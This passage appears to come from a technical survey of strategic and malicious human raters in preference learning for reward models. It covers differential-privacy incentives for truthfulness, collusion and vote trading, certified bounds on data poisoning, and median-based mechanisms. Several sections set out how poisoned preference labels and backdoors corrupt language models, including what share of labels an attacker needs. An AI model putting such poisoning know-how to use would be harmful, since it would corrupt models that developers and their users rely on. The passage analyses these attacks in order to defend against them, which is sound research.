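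Chen and colleagues solve this problem for several settings, including an election between two candidates. Their mechanism publishes only the winner, not the tally. For any fixed noise, if a person's vote doesn't change the winner, lying affects neither the result nor what it reveals. When the vote does change the winner, voting honestly brings a clear benefit, and differential privacy keeps the expected harm from lost privacy small. As ε falls, a voter's influence shrinks but this expected harm shrinks faster, so honesty becomes the better choice once ε is small enough. Applied to preference learning, this argument is a reason to release as little as possible beyond the model, though it works only if raters care about the model.

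Pai and Roth note that exactly truthful mechanisms, in which no individual gains by lying, generally offer no protection against collusion. If such a mechanism is also private, the bound of tanh(kε/2) still applies to a bloc's gain.

### Other raters' uncertainty as noise

All the methods so far add randomness deliberately. Leung and Lui show that uncertainty about other people's reports can sometimes replace that randomness. Under their definition, Bayesian differential privacy, the algorithm can be deterministic because the probabilities come from honest people's preferences, which are drawn independently from some distribution. The definition allows up to k other people to report anything they like.

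A mechanism is k-tolerant if honesty remains nearly optimal for each person even when k others lie arbitrarily. It is r-resilient if no group of r people can give any member more than a small gain by changing its reports. A mechanism that is resilient even while other people are lying is called "persistent". Ordinary differential privacy provides k-tolerance automatically, because its bound holds whatever other people report.

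For utilities with a range of 1, Leung and Lui prove that a coalition of r people can gain at most

rε + 2rδ,

provided that the privacy guarantee allows for at least r − 1 liars. That condition comes from the chain argument. As the proof replaces the members' reports one at a time, the other r − 1 members may all have false reports.

To see how the uncertainty helps, suppose the 200 raters vote on whether the model should write long or short answers, and the majority wins with no added noise. If 190 of them are each equally likely to vote either way, the other ten can change the result about 53% of the time by switching sides together. If each of the 190 has a 60% chance of choosing long answers, the ten can do so only about 2% of the time.

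These figures measure influence, which is an upper limit on the gain from lying. In a vote between two options the gain is zero, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. With three or more options, people may gain by abandoning a favourite that has no chance of winning. Leung and Lui show that when every candidate expects at least a constant share of n votes, coalitions of order n^(1/5) can gain at most about n^(−1/5). Ignoring constants, the limit is about 0.35 for coalitions of three among 200 people, and 0.06 for coalitions of sixteen among a million.

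The result is difficult to apply to reward models. For algorithms that depend only on how many people gave each report, the theorem applies only if every category of report is reasonably common. With 200 raters and a possible bloc of ten, there can be at most 47 categories, which is enough for the 32 answer patterns of five yes-or-no comparisons but not the 64 patterns of six. If all 32 patterns are equally common, the smallest ε the theorem permits is 0.67. The bound on the bloc's gain is then 6.7, which is too large to limit what the bloc can gain.

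Another weakness is the assumption that preferences are independent. Raters who work from the same instructions may give similar answers, and a bloc that has seen earlier labels may be able to predict the others' answers. Deliberately added noise remains unpredictable in both cases.

### Small gains and widespread effects

Even when the tanh bound keeps each member's gain small, it allows the bloc to cause large total losses for everyone else. The bound applies to anyone's utility, including that of honest raters and people who later use the model. At ε = 0.1 per rater, ten liars can therefore lower anyone else's expected utility by at most 0.46. The ten can gain at most 4.6 in total, while the other 190 raters could lose up to 88 and a million users up to 460,000.

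Leung and Lui distinguish their notion of tolerance from immunity, which guarantees that honest people are no worse off when others deviate. Tolerance guarantees only that honesty remains close to the best response, so a rater may have no better option than to answer truthfully and still end up with a much worse model.

Small incentives can also add up without coordination. If all 200 raters decide that careful work isn't worth the effort, each may lose less than 0.05, but together they have replaced the whole dataset. At ε = 0.1, group privacy then allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Privacy limits how much each rater would gain by returning to careful work, so adding more noise can make this problem worse.

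## How many poisoned labels or raters a private learner withstands

A rater might corrupt their labels because a company pays them to make the model recommend its product, or because they want to sabotage the model. This is called data poisoning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the privacy guarantee to calculate the minimum number of units an attacker has to corrupt. At ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least seven to halve the expected distance from their goal. If the unit is a single comparison, one rater can corrupt seven in a few minutes, but if it is everything a rater submits, seven raters have to conspire.

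### A lower limit on the attacker's cost

Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a cost that falls as the trained model gets closer to what the attacker wants. For the company, it could be the share of shopping questions on which the model fails to recommend the product. The attacker knows the whole dataset, the training algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise values the algorithm will draw. The attacker can change, add or delete up to k units.

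If the algorithm is ε-private with δ = 0 and the cost is never negative, then

expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · expected cost on clean data.

Ma and colleagues prove this with the same kind of threshold argument used to bound a rater's gain from misreporting. Changing one unit divides the expected cost by at most e^ε, so changing k units divides it by at most e^(kε).

To divide the cost by τ, an attacker therefore needs at least (1/ε) · ln τ units, rounded up:

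| ε per unit | To halve the cost | To divide it by 10 | To divide it by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 231 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 24 | 47 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the running example, each rater supplies 500 comparisons, more than the 461 in the last column. With a comparison-level ε of 0.01, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single rater dividing the cost by 100. With a rater-level ε of 0.1, one rater can lower the cost by at most 9.5%.

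One person with enough accounts could act as all seven raters. If the stated ε covers only raters joining or leaving the dataset, the minimum number of misreporting raters needed to halve the cost may fall from seven to four.

### Why seven raters may not be enough

The attacker needs at least this many units, but having them doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. Suppose again that the developer will train the model to write long answers if the noisy count of picks for the longer answer exceeds 50,000, with rater-level noise of scale 5,000. The attacker wants long answers, so it tries to reduce the probability of short ones. Seven raters can add at most 3,500 picks for the longer answer.

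If the honest count is 40,000, this lowers the probability of short answers from 93% to 86%, much less than the halving the theorem allows. If the honest count is 60,000, it lowers the probability from 6.8% to 3.4%, which is the full halving. In this example, the attacker reaches the limit only when the model was already likely to do what they wanted.

Ma and colleagues also prove a version for costs that are never positive, which gives a tighter limit when the attacker starts far from their goal. If the clean model recommends the company's product on 1% of shopping questions, the first version allows seven raters to halve the 99% failure rate, raising recommendations to about 50%. With the cost set to minus the share of recommendations, the second version allows the same raters to multiply that share by at most e^0.7, raising it to only about 2%. Both limits hold, so the lower one applies.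 To reach 50%, the company would need at least 40 raters, a fifth of the pool.

### What a positive δ changes

With a positive δ, the theorem also needs a maximum possible cost, because a rare outcome could otherwise have an unlimited effect on the average. For costs between 0 and 1, the lower limit becomes

e^(−kε) · J − δ · (1 − e^(−kε))/(e^ε − 1),

or zero if this is negative, where J is the expected cost on clean data. Without δ, the limit shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. With δ, it reaches zero at a finite k. The definition of privacy lets an outcome with probability δ disappear entirely when one unit changes, so once the attacker's chance of failure is small enough, the guarantee can't prevent it from vanishing.

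If J is 0.5 and δ is 0.00001, the limit reaches zero at 86 raters for a rater-level ε of 0.1. For a comparison-level ε of 0.01, it reaches zero at 623 comparisons, which two raters could supply. But δ matters little for small attacks. Halving the cost at ε = 0.1 still takes at least seven raters, and at 86 raters the limit would be below 0.0001 even without δ.

### Attacks on small regression models

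Ma and colleagues tested the theory on private logistic and ridge regression, with noise added either to the training objective or to the finished model. They chose which items to poison, then adjusted them step by step to bring the trained model closer, on average, to the attacker's goal.

Most experiments used an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1. Under the theorem, an attacker with ten poisoned points could reduce the cost by up to 63%, but Ma and colleagues found no significant reduction. Attacks became more effective as the number of poisoned points rose from 20 to 100. At 100, the theoretical lower limit was less than 0.005% of the clean cost, and the measured costs remained well above it.

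The gap between the theorem's limit and the measured effect of poisoning was still large when the attacker controlled every point. One attack tried to push the model's weights towards chosen values. The attacker's loss, which is lower when the attack works better, was 3.43 with ten poisoned points and 1.20 with all 317 poisoned. The theorem would allow the loss to fall by a factor of more than 10¹³.

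The attacks also worked on real data. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, they pushed the model towards classifying a group of abnormal cases as normal. On 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, poisoning 100 wines noticeably raised the predicted quality of a bad one.

Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap: the theorem uses only the privacy guarantee, not the way the particular algorithm learns, and their attacks may have been too weak. Their figures support the first explanation. A model trained without noise on the fully poisoned points would have had a cost of only about 0.08, so most of the remaining cost came from the learner's noise, which moves the model away from any target, including the attacker's.

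Later work also found more protection than the theorem guarantees. *DP-InstaHide* (2021), which studies privacy from mixing training images and adding noise to them, reports that private methods tend to defend better than the theoretical limit. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls the limit loose, but cites a claim by Jagielski and Oprea that differential privacy alone can't serve as a defence. These findings are compatible if much of the observed protection comes from something other than the privacy guarantee.

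### How much clipping explains

Gradient clipping is a likely source of a private learner's resistance to poisoning. Many poisoning attacks rely on a few examples with unusually large gradients. Without clipping, an example whose gradient is fifty times as long as normal contributes fifty times as much to the model's update. If the developer clips gradients to the normal length, the attacker needs fifty such examples for the same effect.

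Reversed preference labels have this advantage too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a label's gradient is proportional to the probability the reward model assigned to the opposite choice. If the model gives one response an 88% chance of winning, a label for the other response has a gradient about seven times as large as a label for the favored one. Clipping can remove this advantage without any added noise.

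Experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reduced an attack's success rate to 9% on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, using clipping and a noise multiplier of only 0.01. Adding noise reduced the attack's success more than clipping alone. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) calculated that even a multiplier of 0.89 corresponded to ε = 16 in their training on that dataset. A multiplier of 0.01 therefore provides practically no privacy.

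Jagielski and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained hundreds of models on clean and poisoned versions of a clothing-image dataset, replacing between one and eight of its 6,000 training images. They then calculated the smallest ε consistent with how reliably they could tell the two kinds of model apart. A standard attack, which adds a white square to images and changes their labels, gave a value of at most 0.11 when training used clipping but no noise, even though the theoretical ε was infinite.

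They then designed an attack to withstand clipping. It pushes the model in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, where a small shift is easiest to notice. For a small neural network with typical random starting weights, it gave these values:

| | Clipping length 0.5 | Clipping length 1 | Clipping length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| No noise | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

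Shortening the clipping length from 2 to 0.5 reduced the measured value far more than adding enough noise for ε = 4 did. The network's training accuracy was 96% to 98% in every setting, so this protection didn't come from a failure to learn.

But clipping gave no measurable protection when the starting weights were fixed. Without noise, the attack gave a value of 4.54 at every clipping length, the highest measurable with 500 trained models. With noise for ε = 4, the value was at most 0.89. Fixed starting weights may be closer to preference learning, because developers often start from a published language model whose weights an attacker can look up. A developer who relies on clipping alone may therefore have much less protection than the first results suggest.

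These tests measure whether poisoning leaves a detectable trace, which is easier to achieve than serious damage. They still reduce uncertainty about whether weak attacks explain the gap. With fixed starting weights, the measured ε was within a factor of about four to eight of the theoretical ε, so better accounting could lower the stated ε in these settings by at most that factor.

### Tighter guarantees for raters and models

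In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem from single records to whole users. They report that the lower limits are generally tight when few users or records are poisoned, or when the attack is strong.

They also give a condition under which poisoning can't change a model's prediction. Suppose that a reward model with a rater-level ε of 0.1 and δ = 0 gives response A an 80% chance of beating response B, averaged over the randomness in training. Their formula guarantees that A stays ahead if up to six raters misreport. Because there are only two options here, the same privacy guarantee covers nine raters, who can raise B's chance from 20% to at most 49%.

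In Xie and colleagues' experiments, stronger privacy always raised the lower limit on the attacker's cost, but it didn't always protect more predictions. Too much noise narrows the gaps between the options, so it takes fewer dishonest users to change their order. Greater differences between users' data had a similar effect because they made the model less accurate. A pool of raters with varied tastes might face the same problem.

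*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the calculation for DP-SGD by using its whole curve of ε and δ values instead of one pair. It also corrects a 2023 analysis that did not account for gradients shifting more when an attacker poisons more records. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, its method gave higher certified accuracy than earlier privacy accounting.

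The Gaussian measure μ shows how much such a calculation can help. If each rater has μ = 0.1, an 80% prediction is safe from up to eight misreporting raters. Converting μ to an ε of 0.34 at δ = 0.00001 before applying group privacy guarantees its safety from only two, even though the training is the same.

These guarantees apply to the average prediction over many possible training runs. To certify DP-SGD, a developer has to estimate that average by training many models, which would be expensive for a large reward model. The single model the developer releases could still rank the two responses in the wrong order.

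The closest parallel to the choice between protecting single comparisons and protecting everything a rater supplied comes from reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that protects either single steps or whole recorded episodes. Its guarantee has the same form as Ma and colleagues' theorem, with the model's expected reward in place of the attacker's cost. In experiments, Liu, Cullen and colleagues certified that performance would drop by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, whereas an earlier method could certify this for only up to 0.008%.

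Seven percent of 200 raters is 14 people. By Ma and colleagues' simple formula, a developer would need a rater-level ε of about 0.05 to guarantee that 14 raters can't cut expected performance by more than half.

### Poisoned preference labels

When training is not private, attacks on preference data can succeed with very few labels. According to *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, Pathmanathan and colleagues embedded harmful backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the data used for Direct Preference Optimization. Wu and others manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels. In the running example, these shares are 500 and 300 labels, and a single rater supplies at least 500.

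A single rater would have trouble repeating either attack. A backdoor needs a trigger in the prompt, so the attacker has to control some of the prompt text, which label privacy doesn't cover. The label-flipping attack selects the most useful labels from the whole dataset, but a rater can change only the comparisons the developer assigns. Even so, at ε = 0.01 per comparison, the theorem doesn't rule out a 95% reduction in the attacker's cost from 300 flipped labels.

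Recent theoretical papers on preference learning analyze privacy and corrupted labels together. *SquareχPO* (2025) and *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) distinguish between attackers who change labels before randomized response and those who change them afterwards. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) lets an attacker inspect the whole dataset and then change any labels, up to a fixed share of the total. In that model, one rater with 500 false labels has the same power as a hundred raters with five each, so the results don't directly give the number of people an attacker needs.

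*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on how many examples an attacker can change and how far they can alter the text or image, the label and the test input. The framework could describe a rater who controls only labels, but it counts each example separately. For image classifiers, stronger attacks and better calculations have narrowed the gap since 2019. Neither Jagielski and colleagues' attacks nor the 2026 certificates were tested on privately trained reward models with identified raters, where the size of the gap remains unknown.

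## Taking the median of per-rater reward models instead of adding noise

A developer can also limit each rater's influence without adding randomness, by fitting a separate reward model to each rater's labels and taking the median of the results. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues propose this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Under their assumptions, the median leaves a single rater little to gain from misreporting, however many labels that rater supplies. But the median doesn't keep labels secret, and raters who trade votes can gain much more together than any of them could alone.

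### How averaging rewards a lie

The paper assumes a linear reward model with d features, in which each rater has their own weights. An earlier method, pessimistic social welfare maximization, estimates each rater's weights, averages them, and picks the model that scores best after cautiously allowing for estimation error.

A two-rater example shows how to manipulate the median. In it, the features are detail and warmth, and both raters supply enough labels to reveal their weights exactly. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Response A has 0.5 points of each feature, while response B has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth.

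If both raters are honest, the average weights are (½, ½), so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike warmth by choosing the colder of two equally detailed responses, rater 1's reported weights are (1, −1). The average becomes (½, 0), A's score drops to 0.25, and B wins. Rater 1's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, one liar among 200 raters can ruin the model. Suppose the other 199 care only about accuracy, and each gives it 1/199 of the largest weight allowed. The liar claims the largest weight on a feature that nobody cares about, which matches the others' total weight. The model then picks a response that is almost worthless to all of them, and the liar gains very little.

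### The median step by step

The proposed algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's comparisons to estimate that rater's weights.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the rater's true weights. More labels make the region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from every rater's region and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for all possible picks, which gives a set of possible medians.
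4. Score each candidate model by the least favourable median in that set, and choose the model with the highest score.

In the example with 199 honest raters, the median weight on the irrelevant feature is zero, so the lie has no effect.

The truthfulness proof needs one further assumption, that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best model then has as much warmth as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. A rater who wants more warmth already counts on the positive side, and claiming a larger weight doesn't move the median to that side. With exactly known weights, nobody can gain by lying. (With 200 raters, the developer has to use one of the two middle values instead of their average, which a rater in the middle could shift by exaggerating.)

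Without the independence assumption, raters can manipulate the median too. Suppose the developer can choose only between responses A and B, and three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0). The median is (0.6, 0.4), which scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.45. The rater with weights (1, 0.4) slightly prefers B, and can make the median favour it by claiming not to care about warmth. Features of real responses are often linked in this way. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

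### What the guarantees promise

For n raters with m labels each, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater's gain from misreporting is at most of order

κ · √(d/m),

leaving out logarithms. Here κ is larger when the rater's comparisons vary little in features that the model could change. It depends on the assigned responses, so raters can't influence it through their answers.

Raters can still gain somewhat by exaggerating their preferences, because honest labels are random. A rater who prefers the longer response 60% of the time and gives 20 labels has a 13% chance of choosing the shorter one more often, which would give the fitted weight the wrong sign. The rater can avoid that risk by always choosing the longer response. The paper shows that any strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives may exaggerate a preference but never reverses it, and that the bound on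 lost welfare still holds.

That bound compares the chosen model with the one that gives raters the highest average utility. The loss is at most of order

√(d/n) + κ* · n · √(d/m),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best model. With 200 raters, 500 labels each, a single feature and κ* = 1, the second term is about 9, too large to be useful if weights and features are around 1. The factor n probably overstates the problem. If every rater's weight on a feature is wrong by at most some amount, the median is wrong by at most the same amount, however many raters there are.

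The term √(d/n) is too optimistic because the proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their average. This can fail when preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of +1 on length and 40% have a weight of −3. The median is +1 and the average is −0.6, so the algorithm chooses long responses when short ones would give higher average utility. Recruiting more raters doesn't close this gap. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, but in this case the best model does.

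The paper proves that, without restrictions on preferences and available models, any exactly truthful method with n raters can achieve only 1/n of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose each of 200 raters has a different favourite response, but all of them like the same second choice almost as much, so the second choice is clearly best overall. Allan Gibbard's theorem shows that a truthful voting rule can only follow a single voter, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among such rules. With enough possible second choices, a fixed pair will rarely include the right one, so the rule mostly picks one rater's favourite, which has almost no value to the other 199.

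### A thousand labels beside twenty

The paper assumes that each rater supplies the same number of labels to simplify the notation, and notes that the results extend to unequal numbers. Suppose one rater supplies 1,000 labels and fifty others supply 20 each, always comparing responses that differ by one unit of length. The heavy rater chooses the longer response 10% of the time and the others choose it 60% of the time. The longer response wins 35% of the pooled comparisons, so an ordinary reward model would score shorter responses higher. The median of the per-rater models scores longer responses higher, because the heavy rater counts as one of 51.

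The heavy rater also has less to gain by lying. The bound on the gain shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the rater's number of labels, so for equally varied comparisons it is about seven times smaller with 1,000 labels than with 20. Under comparison-level privacy the bound loosens as a rater adds labels, and under rater-level privacy it stays the same.

The raters with few labels cause a different problem. With 20 labels, a rater's estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.46, larger than the true weight of 0.41. These errors mostly cancel in a plain median of the estimates, which would be positive almost every time. But the algorithm accounts for the possibility that they all point the same way. For 95% confidence in all 51 regions together, each light rater's region has to extend about 1.5 in both directions, so the possible medians run from about −1.1 to 1.9. Since the sign is uncertain,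 the algorithm cautiously leaves length at its midpoint. The light raters would need about 280 labels each before it chose longer answers.

Taking the median also gives raters more influence if they split their labels across accounts. If the heavy rater divided the 1,000 labels among fifty accounts, those accounts would have as many votes as all the other raters combined.

### Vote trading

With one feature and exactly known weights, a bloc of raters can't gain by lying. Suppose 120 of 200 raters want longer answers, with a weight of 0.4, and 80 want shorter ones, with a weight of −0.4. If ten of the 80 choose the shorter response 90% of the time instead of 60%, the average weight becomes negative, but the median stays at 0.4. A company that wanted short answers would have to pay at least twenty of the 120 to switch sides.

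With two features, raters can trade votes. Suppose five members of a ten-rater bloc have weights of 3 on length and −1 on warmth, and the other five have −1 on length and 3 on warmth. Among the other 190 raters, 94 want more of each feature and 96 want less. If everyone is honest, a majority of 101 to 99 opposes more of each feature. If all ten bloc members claim to want more of both, a majority of 104 to 96 favors more of each.

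When each feature can range from −1 to 1, the trade raises every member's utility from −2 to 2, on a scale from −4 to 4. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is a gain of 0.5, slightly more than the 0.46 that a rater-level ε of 0.1 would allow. If members cared nine times as much about one feature as the other, the gain would be 0.8. More labels wouldn't reduce the gain, because it doesn't come from estimation error.

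Kleine Buening and colleagues prove nothing about coalitions. Their guarantee covers one rater who deviates while everyone else's data stay fixed. The privacy bound can be extended to a group one member at a time because it limits a rater's effect on anyone's utility, but the truthfulness guarantee can't, because it limits only what raters gain for themselves. It therefore doesn't rule out a trade in which each member gives up something minor to help a partner.

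*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) comes closer to the problem by treating each group of people as one strategic player that wants the model to give the group's favourite response as often as possible. The paper bounds what a group can gain in equilibrium, which is a weaker property than exact truthfulness. But each group has a single favourite, unlike the vote traders.

### Ordinary training as a vote

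A newer result suggests that ordinary training on pooled labels may need less correction than the two-rater example implies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities it learned. If utilities are linear in known features and the model gets the same mix of questions after release as in training, it has the same effect on everyone's utility as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice.

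If raters always choose the response they prefer, this amounts to a separate weighted vote on each question. With only two options in each vote, no rater can gain by lying.

Raters whose choices are noisy benefit from exaggerating. A rater who picks the longer response 60% of the time can always do better by picking it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the difference from the truthful vote shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive, but their bound depends on the question on which each rater is most evenly split. The relevant factor is 0.14 for a question that a rater would answer the same way 88% of the time, and 0.67 for one at 60%.

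A rater's weight in the vote is their share of the labels on that question. If the rater with 1,000 labels and the fifty with 20 all work on the same mix of questions, the heavy rater has 50% of the weight and each of the others has 1%. If only one rater judged a question, that rater has all the weight. The vote is truthful as long as the weights don't depend on the answers, even if they are very unequal. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the majority breaks this condition. Raters who choose how many labels to submit can also increase their own weight.

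The random-rater equivalence also limits the influence of blocs, although the paper doesn't state this. Raters who supply 5% of the labels on every question, such as ten of 200 equally active raters, can change anyone's expected utility by at most 5% of its range. This holds without any privacy noise, even if the raters trade votes. The heavy rater with half the labels could still change utilities by up to half their range.

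The disadvantage is that the model copies the raters' disagreements. If 60% of them prefer response A, it still chooses B 40% of the time, and the theorem would no longer apply if the model were trained to always pick the higher-scoring response. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random rater can, in the worst case, achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The loss was limited in their four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. On the language-model data, from 2,387 annotators, some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

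### Secrecy, and accuracy with few raters

The median provides no differential privacy. With an odd number of raters, the median weight on each feature is one rater's exact fitted weight, so publishing the medians discloses it. Releasing only the language model can also leak information. For example, if the other raters split evenly on warmth, an observer can tell from the model's warmth which side the last rater took.

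A developer could compute the medians privately, but they would be much less accurate with a small pool of raters. A private median is typically off by at least about 1/ε places in the ranking of raters. Dividing a rater-level ε of 0.1 equally among ten features leaves 0.01 for each, so each median would be off by about 100 places among 200 raters.

Without that noise, the median can work well with few raters if each supplies many labels. As shown earlier, no algorithm with a rater-level ε of 0.1 can reliably learn five separate yes-or-no preferences from 40 raters, however many labels they supply. The median without noise will learn all five if a clear majority agrees on each preference and each rater supplies enough labels.

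The number of features matters more for the median than for private training. Private training pools all 100,000 labels in the running example, while the median requires fitting each rater's model to only 500. That may be enough for ten or twenty features, but 500 comparisons can't determine the 1,000 weights in the last layer of a small reward model. A developer with a fixed labeling budget therefore has reason to recruit more raters when adding privacy noise, but to collect more labels from each rater when using the median.
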